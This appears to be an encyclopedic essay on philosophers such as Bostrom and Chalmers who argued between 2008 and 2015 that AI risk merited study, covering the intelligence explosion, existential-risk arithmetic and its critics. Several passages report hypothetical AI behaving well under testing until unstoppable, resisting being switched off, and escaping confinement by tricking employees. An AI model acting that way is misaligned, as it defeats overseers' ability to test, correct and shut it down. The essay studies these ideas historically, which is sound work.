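# Academic philosophers who argued that AI risk deserved serious attention, 2008–2015

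## The argument about AI risk and its academic standing around 2008

Between 2008 and 2015, a small number of academic philosophers argued that the risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) deserved serious study, which is not the same as predicting a disaster. They included Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord at the University of Oxford, David Chalmers at the Australian National University and Huw Price at the University of Cambridge. They made the case in journal papers, public lectures and newspapers, when most discussion of the subject took place outside universities.

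The central idea was decades old by 2008. It goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who broke German codes with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park during the Second World War.

### Good's intelligence explosion

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. Designing machines is intellectual work, so this machine could design a more intelligent machine than people could. People designed the machine itself, so it could design one more intelligent than itself. Its successor could do the same, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

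The step most open to doubt is the one from being more intelligent to being better at making intelligence. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) noted that each improvement makes the machines better at finding further improvements, but that the easiest improvements come first. They thought an intelligence explosion would probably still be fast, partly because hardware might be plentiful by the time anyone wrote the right software, so that many copies could run at once and at high speed. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) gave an example in which no explosion occurs. A 10% gain in intelligence yields only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, so the total gain levels off at about 21%.

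People who quote Good tend to present him as predicting the last invention that humanity need ever make. The documentary filmmaker James Barrat pointed out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that they usually leave out Good's condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also leave out the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." In 1965, Good was hopeful about these machines and already aware that controlling them was a separate problem.

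The intelligence explosion is also called "the singularity". The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced the word in 1983, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It has caused a fair amount of confusion, because some writers use it for any technological change too fast to predict, and others for a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. The infinite version combines Good's idea with a second one, that computing speed doubles every two years of designers' work. If the designers are themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit inside four years, which is physically impossible. Chalmers used the word only for Good's recursive process, which doesn't require anything to become infinite, and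 it has that meaning here.

### Superintelligence, existential risk and harm without malice

Superintelligence means intelligence far beyond that of the most intelligent human. Chalmers suggested a gap at least as large as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse.

The term "existential risk" comes from the philosophical side. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, used it for a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade would not qualify, however horrible, Bostrom wrote, because humanity could eventually recover. He also meant risk in the subjective sense, based on what people know at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some worry that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so,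 but Bostrom counted it as an existential risk in 1945 because nobody deciding then could be sure.

A superintelligent machine could be dangerous even if nobody meant any harm, because almost any goal takes energy and materials, which people also need to stay alive. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that if such a system found uses for the available energy that served its goals better than supporting human life did, people would be unlikely to survive, even without any resentment or rebellion on its part. Bostrom gave the example of a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, and kills the person who asked. Testing might not catch the fault, because a system with bad goals could behave well until nobody was able to stop it. These arguments rest on disputable assumptions. Yudkowsky and colleagues assumed that many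 AI systems would tend towards maximising some goal, and Bostrom said openly that he was assuming a large intellectual advantage would bring the power to act on it.

### Where people discussed it before 2010

Chalmers wrote in 2010 that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had not taken the great interest in the subject that one might expect. Good was an eminent academic, but his article had been largely unappreciated. The discussion had moved to internet forums, popular books and media, and workshops run by the Singularity Institute.

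Luke Muehlhauser's history of the subject, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, posted under the name lukeprog (2012), traced many of the ideas to a mailing list that the extropians, a circle of technological optimists, started in 1991. Hundreds of discussions took place there, and Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later developed some of the ideas in public. But subscribers had agreed to keep the early exchanges private, so scholars could not cite or criticise them. By late 2008 the argument was public, and Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held a long online debate about whether generally intelligent machines would be able to improve their own capabilities. They later collected the debate as a book.

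The Singularity Institute, an independent Californian organisation later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did some research, took in visiting fellows and held an annual conference called the Singularity Summit. Chalmers spoke at the 2009 Summit in New York, and by his own account the invitation spurred him to think further about the subject. His paper on the intelligence explosion, the best-known academic paper on the topic, grew out of that conference, which no university had organised.

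Chalmers suggested that academics had stayed away perhaps because of the idea's "highly speculative flavor." Bostrom had said something similar in 2002 about existential risks in general, blaming the speculative and interdisciplinary nature of the subject, the newness of the technologies, and a reluctance to think hard about something depressing. Neither man had asked the academics in question, and both wanted the subject to get more attention, so their explanations deserve some caution.

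Academics may also have been wary because people who wrote about the singularity often predicted when it would happen. Chalmers listed several such predictions: Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, Yudkowsky in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021 (he later marked the article obsolete), and Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2030. AI research already had a long record of confident forecasts that failed, and Chalmers conceded that these failures should change what people believe. A researcher in 2008 who had lived through some of them could be wary of new forecasts without being prejudiced against speculation. This record is a good reason to doubt the dates, but a much weaker reason to ignore Good's argument, which contains no date.

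Chalmers listed some exceptions to the neglect, including papers by Bostrom (1998 and 2003) and Hanson (2008), work by the robotics researcher Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998), and a 2005 piece by Douglas Hofstadter, who ran an AI laboratory at Indiana University. Hofstadter had also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had arranged various activities more recently. Of these four people, only Bostrom was a philosopher by profession. Chalmers cited Hofstadter as a sceptic about forecasts that a singularity would arrive within decades.

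AI risk had a small foothold in academic publishing before Chalmers wrote about it. In 2008 Oxford University Press published *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which included Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. In July 2009 people connected with the Singularity Institute gave papers at a European conference on computing and philosophy, including one on arms control and intelligence explosions.

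Others who worked on such risks remembered the period much as Chalmers did. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, wrote that the singularity had until recently been less popular with philosophers than with mathematicians, AI researchers and futurists, but he was introducing a symposium on Chalmers's paper and quoted Chalmers at length, so his account is hardly independent. The astronomer Martin Rees is a better source. In his preface to Beard, Rees and colleagues (2023), *The Era of Global Risk*, he recalled that extreme threats of every kind had received "minimal attention" until recently, far less than routine accidents. If he is right, AI risk was neglected along with other extreme threats, and the singularity's odd reputation only partly explains why.

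### Three different claims

Someone who says that AI risk is serious may mean that an AI disaster is likely, only that one is possible and worth studying, or that a particular piece of work should get money. People often treat these as one claim, but each needs its own support.

A claim that disaster is likely needs a probability and some grounds for it. Good came close to making this claim near the end of his life. In a 1998 biographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's former assistant, Good revised the opening sentence of his 1965 paper, writing that he now suspected "survival" should read "extinction". He thought international competition would keep people from preventing a takeover by the machines. But he described extinction only as something he suspected, and gave no probability.

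The case for study requires much less. Good had made it in 1970, in a passage that lukeprog reprinted. He argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, the effects would be so enormous, "good or bad", that it was not too early to discuss them, and that somebody should start an association for the purpose. Chalmers made the same case in his 2012 reply to commentators, again titled *The Singularity*. He wrote that if there was even a 1% chance of a singularity in the next century, at least a hundred people or so should be thinking hard about it now. He admitted that their thinking might not improve the outcome, but said nobody could judge that without first doing a good deal of it.

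This argument relies on expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. When the whole human future is at stake, an outcome with a small probability can still dominate the sum. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) held that on many theories of value, even fairly small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. The obvious worry is that this proves too much, since anyone can invent a catastrophe and assign it a small probability. The probability therefore needs an argument to support it, which is why Good's reasoning matters even to someone who thinks it will probably turn out wrong. Chalmers also asks for little, since a hundred people is fewer than many universities employ in a single faculty.

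An exchange from 2003 shows that one could take machine intelligence seriously without thinking it likely soon or having a settled view on whether it would end badly. Bostrom had argued that the prospect of machines outsmarting humans deserved serious attention because it had a substantial probability of happening within 50 years and the consequences would be immense. One critic, Ellen Jenkins, agreed that it deserved attention but rejected his probability estimate. In *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, Bostrom defended both claims against her, but he left outside the paper's scope the question of whether machine intelligence would raise or lower the overall risk to humanity.

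A donor also needs some reason to believe that this work, by these people, would help more than the same money spent elsewhere. Chalmers's hundred people could be thinking about almost anything to do with the singularity. Yudkowsky and colleagues were more specific. They wanted theoretical work on systems that can modify themselves and still keep stable goals, research on safe ways to emulate human brains, models of how AI risks might develop, and better institutions for forecasting and international cooperation. They offered their own institute as the place to start this work, so they had a stake in whether it was funded. They also wrote that they did not see it as their job to predict whether the intelligence explosion would go well or badly, since if the outcome were fixed "there would be no point in trying to intervene". By the same reasoning, someone certain of a disaster that nothing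 could avert would have no reason to pay for research.

The philosophers discussed below did not all defend the same claim. They can be grouped by whether they argued that disaster was likely, that it was a possibility worth studying, or that particular work was worth funding. The main dates follow, starting with Chalmers's talk at the Summit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2009 | Chalmers speaks at the Singularity Summit in New York |
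| 2010 | Chalmers gives a plenary talk at the Tucson consciousness conference; he and Awret plan a symposium |
| 10 May 2010 | Chalmers lectures on the singularity at Oxford |
| 2010 | The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* publishes Chalmers's paper |
| 2012 | The same journal publishes the first symposium issue (vol. 19, nos. 1–2) |
| 2012 | Chalmers replies to the commentators (vol. 19, no. 7) |
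| 2012 | Price, Rees and Jaan Tallinn found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge |
| 2013 | *Global Policy* publishes Bostrom's paper on existential risk as a global priority |
| April 2013 | Springer publishes *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of scientific and philosophical essays |
| July 2014 | Oxford University Press publishes Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in Britain |

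## Nick Bostrom: from the philosophy of probability to superintelligence

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish-born philosopher whose best-known book is about AI. He wrote his doctorate on a problem about probability, but he had already written his first paper on superintelligence in 1997, three years before he finished the doctorate.

### Early work on machines and on probability

According to Bostrom's *Curriculum Vitae*, his first degree, at Gothenburg from 1992 to 1994, included artificial intelligence as well as philosophy, mathematics and logic. In 1996 he wrote a master's thesis on computational neuroscience in London and started his doctorate at the London School of Economics. Khatchadourian (2015) writes in *The Doomsday Invention*, a *New Yorker* profile, that Bostrom also found the extropians' mailing list that year and became an active member. Soon afterwards he co-founded the World Transhumanist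 Association. Transhumanists want people to use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, and the extropians among them hoped that superintelligent machines would help. Bostrom therefore came to superintelligence through people who were looking forward to it, in a movement whose spirit he later described as "gung-ho techno-cheerleading".

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) estimated when computers would match the human brain. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, which comes to roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second. Hans Moravec's earlier estimate, based on the retina, was 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, the best machines would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. For the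 software, Bostrom suggested copying the brain's methods of learning. He thought neuroscientists might know enough to do this in about fifteen years, which he called a "wild guess".

The hardware forecast held up better than the software guess. In a 2005 postscript, Bostrom noted that an IBM supercomputer had passed the lower figure but that general AI had seen no dramatic breakthrough. In a March 2008 postscript, he explained that he had set out the case for superintelligence by 2033 without denying that there was a case against it. Overall, he put the probability of superintelligence by that date at less than 50%.

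Bostrom discusses danger only briefly in the 1998 paper, when he considers whether people would choose to build such machines. He wrote that it was contentious whether programmers could guarantee that a superintelligence would never harm humans. He thought people would build one if they had that guarantee, and would probably build one even without it, because of profit, curiosity, ideology and military demand. This was already a worry about control, although he did not yet say how bad the result might be.

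Bostrom wrote his doctoral thesis on observation selection effects, which are biases that arise because someone must exist to observe the evidence. For example, any civilisation that studies its past will find that it has survived so far, whether its chances were good or terrible.

The dissertation centred on the Doomsday Argument, which uses a person's place in the order of human births to draw conclusions about how long humanity will last. Suppose that about 100 billion people have been born so far, and that the total number who will ever live is equally likely to be 200 billion or 20 trillion. Someone who reasons as if they were a random member of the whole series would give any particular birth rank a probability of 1 in 200 billion in the first case and 1 in 20 trillion in the second. The first probability is a hundred times larger, so learning one's birth rank raises the probability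 of the shorter future from 50% to about 99%. The obvious objection is to the assumption that people should think of themselves as random members of that series, and Bostrom himself has called the argument controversial. According to Khatchadourian, the work baffled Bostrom's advisers, who respected him, rarely agreed with him and mostly left him alone. Routledge published his book *Anthropic Bias: Observation Selection Effects in Science and Philosophy* in 2002.

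This work is about how to estimate the chance of extinction when the historical record is a poor guide, not about machines, but Bostrom kept using it. He argued, for instance, that finding fossils on Mars would be terrible news because it would suggest that life starts easily. If it does, and we still see no alien civilisations, then something probably stops most of them at a later stage, possibly one that humanity has yet to reach. In 2012 he and Carl Shulman applied the same kind of reasoning to AI in their reply to Chalmers.

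Bostrom was interested in both probability and AI from the beginning. An author's note from BenBella Books, written when he taught at Yale in the early 2000s, lists probability theory and the implications of AI among his research interests, along with nanotechnology and genetics. AI later became his main focus. Around 2009 he was working on a long book about existential risks of every kind. Khatchadourian reported that while the AI chapter grew, many of the other problems came to seem less compelling to Bostrom, who eventually pasted the chapter into a new file that became *Superintelligence*.

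Bostrom also chose this work because he expected superintelligent minds to do conventional philosophy better than people could. He compared himself to someone helping to dig a subway line with a small shovel, who knows that a giant bulldozer will arrive tomorrow and that it might be more useful to put up a sign showing the bulldozer where to dig. This reasoning only makes sense for someone who expects superintelligence fairly soon, so few of his colleagues had the same reason to change what they worked on.

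### The exchange in *Futures*

Bostrom published his first sustained argument for paying attention to AI in the journal *Futures* in 2003, alongside five critical commentaries and his reply. He argued that machines had a substantial probability of outsmarting humans within 50 years, that the consequences would be immense, and that the possibility therefore deserved serious attention.

*When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) divides the problem of building human-level AI into three parts. Bostrom thought input and output were trivial because cameras, speakers and robot arms already existed. He thought hardware as powerful as the brain would almost certainly arrive well before 2050. Software was the hard part, but he argued that human brains prove the problem has a solution, which researchers could in principle copy. He admitted that nobody could put a rigorous date on this, including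 people who were confident that AI was centuries away, and added that picturing 2050 without human-level AI also requires a big assumption.

For the second step, he described what would follow from human-level AI. A program costs almost nothing to copy, so one artificial mind could quickly become many. If computing speed doubled every two years, the same program would run 128 times as fast after fourteen years. Research in every other field would speed up. The machines would also be able to make their own plans, so it would be a mistake to think of them only as tools. He did not claim that an intelligence explosion was certain, since the easy improvements might run out first, and he saw no clear way to tell whether they would.

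One commentator, Jerry Ravetz, thought that anyone who knew how badly computer systems malfunction would soon stop fantasising about ever smarter machines. He argued that software becomes more bloated and full of errors as it grows, which could cancel out the gains from faster hardware. Bostrom replied in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* that this was at most a problem for programs that people write out rule by rule. Brains work well even though their parts are unreliable and haphazardly arranged, so a machine modelled on the brain could tolerate errors in the same way. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that complexity must stop progress, but it gives no reason to expect success within 50 years, and Bostrom conceded that software seemed harder than the other two parts.

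Steve Fuller accepted the first step but rejected the second. He held that knowledge changes history when a critical mass of fairly well-off people can use it, and that Bostrom had given no reason to think ordinary people would have access to superhuman machines. Bostrom replied that a few such machines could change a great deal by inventing things that then spread widely. His main example was the molecular assembler, a device that would build products, including copies of itself, molecule by molecule. This reply relies heavily on a technology nobody had built. His point that AI could be copied cheaply answers Fuller better, because it only requires AI to be software.

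Ravetz also welcomed the article as a warning that would let people draw "the lines of struggle" without delay. But Bostrom wrote that people understood so little about the consequences that they should keep open minds and try not to polarise the debate.

### The value of a very small reduction in risk

The 2003 argument depends on a substantial probability, but *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) makes one that works even if the probabilities are tiny. This newer argument covers existential risks of all kinds, and Bostrom listed machine superintelligence among the areas that are far more important than those academics find easier to study.

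Bostrom started from a passage by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Unlike most people, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was larger than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war would prevent all future generations from existing.

Bostrom then estimated how many people that might be. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁸ years of human life still to come, or 10¹⁶ lives of about a century each. Reducing the probability of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) would therefore save 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives in expectation, or in his words, "a hundred times the value of a million human lives."

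This was his conservative estimate, because it left out space travel and minds that run on computers. With both included, he got at least 10⁵² lives. Even if this figure had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, which is 10²⁰ lives. His premises give 10³⁰, so he understated his own case by a factor of ten billion. Such an error is easy to miss in numbers so far from ordinary experience, and Khatchadourian repeated the smaller figure in the *New Yorker*.

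Bostrom proposed "maxipok", a rule of thumb to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He meant it as a help in setting priorities and said it was not valid in every case, since there are other moral goals. He also stated that the calculation assumes that lives usually have positive value, that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and that it makes no difference when a life takes place or whether the person already exists.

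### Objections to the calculation

Many people are reluctant to let such a small probability decide anything. Bostrom had written about this difficulty in "Pascal's Mugging" (2009), a short dialogue in which a mugger from another dimension promises the philosopher Blaise Pascal an enormous reward for handing over his wallet. However little Pascal believes him, the mugger can always name a reward big enough that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value. This result seems wrong, and some philosophers conclude that people should ignore or discount very small probabilities. In a note to the 2013 paper, Bostrom acknowledged that "extremely small chances" raise unresolved problems for theories that add up value, and he set them aside.

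A defender can reply that existential risk differs from the mugging because the probability of catastrophe is not tiny. Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%. He warned that such estimates are subjective and that the best figure might be much higher or lower. An informal poll, mostly of academic experts on global catastrophes, had given a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. The tiny number in his example is the amount by which one effort reduces the risk. A programme that lowered the risk by one percentage point would not rely on tiny probabilities.

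This is a good reply on behalf of a government or a whole field of research, but it helps a single donor less, because the donor's own contribution may really be that small. It is also unclear whether anyone could know that an effort reduces the risk by 10⁻⁸ and doesn't increase it, and a slight doubt about the direction of such a small effect can cancel the expected benefit. Bostrom warned that attempts to deal with existential risk could easily backfire, for example if governments used them to justify aggression or oppressive security services.

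Bostrom also argued against trusting very small estimates of danger, drawing on work with Toby Ord and others. Suppose an analysis puts the chance of some disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then about one in a million, a thousand times higher than the estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake. This matters for AI because any proof of safety would be new and hard to check.

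Another objection is that people who may never exist do not count in the way the calculation requires. On one common view, it is good to make existing people happy, but there is no particular reason to create more happy people. Someone who holds this view can count only the people already alive, about seven billion in 2013, so the same reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth about 70 lives instead of a hundred million.

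Bostrom did not try to refute this view. He argued that many other views also give reasons to prevent extinction. The philosopher Robert Adams, for instance, held that people owe some loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project. Extinction would also frustrate many strong preferences of living people, and the present generation may have a duty to pass on what it inherited. Bostrom admitted that these views differ on how bad extinction would be and how much priority it deserves, and he cited James Lenman, who thinks it largely doesn't matter when humanity ends, as long as it isn't too soon. These replies support the claim that existential risk matters a great deal, but they don't show that so small a reduction is worth a hundred million lives. But someone who counts only living people still has a strong reason to care about a large reduction, since by the same arithmetic a full percentage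 point is worth 70 million lives.

The most technical objection came a decade later from David Thorstad, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he accepted Bostrom's ethical assumptions but questioned the arithmetic. To last a billion years, humanity has to survive ten million centuries in a row. If the risk in each century is *r*, the chance of surviving them all is (1 − *r*)^10,000,000, which reaches 10⁻⁸ only if *r* is below about two in a million. The people who worry most about existential risk tend to put this century's figure at 15–20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. So a reduction that Bostrom presented as minute would require an enormous fall in the risk of each century, and people alive today have little control over most of those centuries.

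Thorstad worked out the consequences in another paper, *High risk, low reward*. In the simplest model there, every century of human life has the same value *v* and the same risk of extinction *r*. The expected value of the future is then

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

With an existential risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four times as much as one century. With a risk of 0.1%, it is worth almost a thousand times as much. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f*, while leaving later risks unchanged, adds exactly *fv*, where *v* is the value of one century. Even removing this century's risk adds the value of only one more century, so pessimism about existential risk does not strengthen the case for reducing it. An absolute reduction, say from 20% to 19%, adds less value the higher the risk is.

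Bostrom's population figure of a billion people at a time, living about a century each, makes *v* equal to 10⁹ lives. In this model, an absolute reduction of 10⁻⁸ in this century's risk is worth 10⁻⁸ × *v*/*r*. If *r* is 20%, that is 50 lives, compared with Bostrom's figure of a hundred million.

The best reply is that the risk may be high now and much lower later, which Thorstad calls the "time of perils" hypothesis. Suppose the risk falls after this century to one in a million per century and stays there. If humanity survived this century, it could then expect to last about another million centuries, and the same reduction of 10⁻⁸ would be worth about ten million lives. Even with only a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true, the reduction would still be worth about 100,000. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a forum post, also defends the case for reducing the risk,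 starting from the larger estimate of 10⁵² lives. But *High risk, low reward* describes the hypothesis as poorly supported, and once the result depends on a probability somebody has chosen for the hypothesis, the worry about tiny probabilities returns.

Bostrom gave three reasons in 2013 to expect the risk to fall. Once people had settled many planets, no disaster on one of them could kill everyone. A civilisation that had already invented most possible technologies would have few dangerous ones left to discover. It would also have superintelligence, or superintelligent advisers, to help it foresee dangers. If he was right about superintelligence, it is both one of the largest risks and a reason to expect safety afterwards, so it makes sense to concentrate on getting the transition right. His figures are much too high if he was wrong about all three.

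None of these objections weakens his 2003 argument much. Someone who discounts tiny probabilities, counts only living people and expects humanity to last just a few more centuries can still think that a substantial chance of machines outsmarting humans within 50 years deserves serious attention.

### The argument of *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* (2014) is mostly about what could go wrong with such machines and what might prevent it. Khatchadourian thought that its contribution was to apply the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of existing ideas. The central argument goes roughly like this:

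1. People will probably be able to build machines with human-level intelligence, whether by programming them, by copying the brain or in some other way.
2. Superintelligence could follow quickly, before anyone has had much time to react.
3. A superintelligent system might be powerful enough to get what it wanted even if people opposed it.
4. Great intelligence does not guarantee goals that people would approve of.
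5. Almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, develop technology and prevent people from switching it off.
6. So unless people work out in advance how to make such a system do what they want, which Bostrom called the "control problem", it could cause human extinction.

Bostrom supported the second step with more than Good's intelligence explosion. He imagined researchers working for decades to match the intelligence of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, and then, after still more work, the village idiot. People think of the village idiot and the scientific genius as far apart, but their brains are almost identical. The last stretch might therefore be short, and slow progress could continue without alarming anyone until researchers were one step away from a radically superintelligent machine. This is a good reason not to treat human level as a natural stopping place, but it is weaker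 evidence about speed. The similarity between the two brains shows that a small change in a brain can make a large difference to what it can do, but researchers who build a machine in another way may not find the corresponding change easy to make.

The fifth step assumes that the machine pursues goals. One could instead build a machine that only answers questions. Bostrom had considered this proposal in a 2012 paper with his colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, and he told Khatchadourian that it was "not so clear" that such a machine would be safer, because it might contain processes that behave like agents. To answer a hard question well, it might have to run experiments, which might require things that belong to other people. Bostrom claimed only that the simple solution might fail, which is enough to justify research on it.

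Several AI researchers objected that superintelligence was too far off to think about usefully. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, agreed that his field would one day have to face deep philosophical questions, but said that much of his disagreement with Bostrom came down to time scales. Bostrom opened the book with a fable about sparrows who decide to find an owl to help and protect them. Finding an owl's egg seems so difficult that they put off the question of how to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom worried that the control problem might take longer to solve than AI itself, in which case it could be right to start work even when AI is a long way off. How early to start depends on how long each problem would take to solve, which neither Bostrom nor Etzioni knew.

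Bostrom wrote in the book that many of its points were probably wrong, and added in an endnote that he didn't know which ones. He told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to "cranks", and that academics stayed away because they didn't want to be mistaken for crackpots.

### How he put it to the public, and how worried he was

In a 2015 TED talk, Bostrom gave a general audience a short version of the argument. He compared Kanzi, a bonobo who had learned about 200 symbols, with the physicist Edward Witten. He said their brains are basically the same, though one is somewhat larger and perhaps wired a little differently. Yet in his account, this small difference separates living in trees from building intercontinental missiles. He inferred that any further change to the physical basis of thinking could have enormous consequences.

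He then asked the audience to imagine an AI with the goal of making people smile. While it is weak, it does amusing things. Once it is superintelligent, it takes control of the world and puts electrodes into people's facial muscles, because that is more effective. He called this a cartoon example, and concluded from it that anyone who tells a very powerful system to maximise something should make sure their definition of it includes everything they care about.

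Bostrom also considered whether people could switch the machine off or keep it confined. Chimpanzees and Neanderthals had good reasons to stop humans, he said, but failed because humans can anticipate threats and plan around them. Isolating the machine from the internet might not work either, since human hackers regularly get past such barriers by tricking employees. He concluded that a superintelligence must share human values so that it is safe even if it escapes. The AI could use its intelligence to learn those values, without anyone writing out a complete list, provided its designers had set up its motivation correctly.

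In the same talk, Bostrom said he was "fairly optimistic" that people could solve the control problem. He described it as difficult, though less difficult than building superintelligence. He worried that somebody might build superintelligence before anyone had worked out how to make it safe.

In a September 2014 article for general readers, Bostrom (2014) wrote that human-level machine intelligence was very likely if science and technology kept advancing, and that superintelligence would come shortly afterwards. He added that this was not certain, since some other catastrophe might happen first. He had no strong opinion about when it would happen, and complained that some reviewers of his book believed he did. In 2015 he told Khatchadourian only that it was "not a ridiculous prospect" that it could happen within the lifetimes of people then alive.

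In one of the book's more alarming passages, Bostrom compares humanity, faced with a possible intelligence explosion, to small children playing with a bomb. He meant that people are unprepared, and he added that they had little idea when it would go off. The 10–20% figure in his 2013 paper came from other people's estimates and covered all existential risks combined. Khatchadourian observed that Bostrom rarely makes concrete predictions. Bostrom thought superintelligence was very likely to come eventually, that it could cause human extinction if people did not prepare, and that preparation had a fair chance of working. His position went further than saying that the subject deserved study, because he also recommended a particular kind of research, but it fell short of saying that disaster was likely.

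People's responses sometimes frustrated Bostrom. At a Royal Society meeting in London in 2015, an audience member told him that people could not contain the kind of AI that was coming and would have to work with it, or even for it. Bostrom answered that people tended to fall into two camps, those who thought the problem was hopeless and those who thought it would solve itself. He pointed out that both views imply that nobody needs to make any effort now.

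### The Future of Humanity Institute and its closure

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin, a futurist who had made a fortune in technology. Its researchers studied questions that had no other university home, such as whether a continent-wide famine could set off political events that ended in human extinction. One fellow investigated whether a runaway process could turn ordinary matter into dark matter and destroy most of the known universe, and concluded that this was highly unlikely. The institute named two of its meeting rooms after Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers who each helped prevent a nuclear war.

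AI was part of the institute's work early on. According to Bostrom's CV, he and Sandberg wrote a technical report on whole brain emulation in 2008 and another on a machine intelligence survey in 2011. In 2013 he, Armstrong and Shulman produced a model of an AI race, and in 2014 he and the philosopher Vincent Müller published a survey of expert opinion. The institute shared its offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Toby Ord worked with both. In 2015 Elon Musk gave the institute $1.5 million to set up a policy unit. Bostrom remembered "long years when nobody else seemed to pay attention at all".

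FHI closed in April 2024, after nineteen years. Bostrom's CV gives the date but no reason. He left his Oxford professorship the same year and founded the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, where he is the principal researcher.

His more recent writing is less about whether machines will harm people. *Deep Utopia*, published in March 2024, a few weeks before the institute closed, is about life and meaning in a "solved world", a phrase from its subtitle. In a paper listed for 2025, he and Shulman discuss digital minds and society, and his CV lists the moral status of such minds among his recent interests. This is more a return to an old theme than a change of mind. At the Royal Society he had said that it "would be tragic if machine intelligence were never developed to its full capacity", and had called machine intelligence the portal humanity has to pass through to reach its long-term potential.

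Bostrom had already explained why it was hard to decide whether to try to delay superintelligence in his 2003 reply to Rakesh Kapoor, a critic who thought its development undesirable. Even if machine intelligence increased the overall risk to humanity, he argued, people would have to weigh that risk against the benefits. And even if the risks were greater, it was "very far from obvious" that trying to slow development would make it safer.

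## David Chalmers: an argument for superintelligence in an academic journal

David Chalmers became known for his work on consciousness, especially his 1996 book *The Conscious Mind*. In 2010 he directed the Centre for Consciousness at the Australian National University. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) called him "a leading authority on consciousness".

Chalmers separates the "easy" problems about the mind, such as how people walk or use language, from what he calls the hard problem, which is why any of this feels like something from the inside. He illustrates it with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary creature that behaves exactly like a person but has no experience. He discussed these ideas with the broadcaster Chris Hayes in a podcast episode, MS NOW's *The AI End Game* (2026), which the online user ry (2026) transcribed in *Are you a ‘PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE’?* He designed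 his argument about superintelligence so that it would not depend on any answer to the hard problem.

### From Hofstadter's laboratory to the Singularity Summit

Chalmers studied mathematics in Australia and then at Oxford, but became more interested in consciousness. He told Hayes, in ry's transcript, that he started writing to Douglas Hofstadter, whose book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had influenced him when he was growing up. He then moved to the United States to do his doctorate in Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University.

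Chalmers first thought about an intelligence explosion there, in the early 1990s. In his 2012 reply to commentators, he wrote that the idea had felt like his own, but that others had probably influenced him, since he already knew Hans Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children*. In 1996 he argued for the possibility on the Australian television programme *Lateline*, in a discussion with AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. In 1997 he found the word "singularity" on Eliezer Yudkowsky's website, along with the idea that machines might become faster and more intelligent at the same time. The thought that all of human history might converge on a single point fascinated him, and he was a little disappointed that later discussions made less of it.

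Chalmers had taken superintelligence seriously for well over a decade before he wrote about it for academics, and he had learned about it partly from informal sources that most academics ignored.

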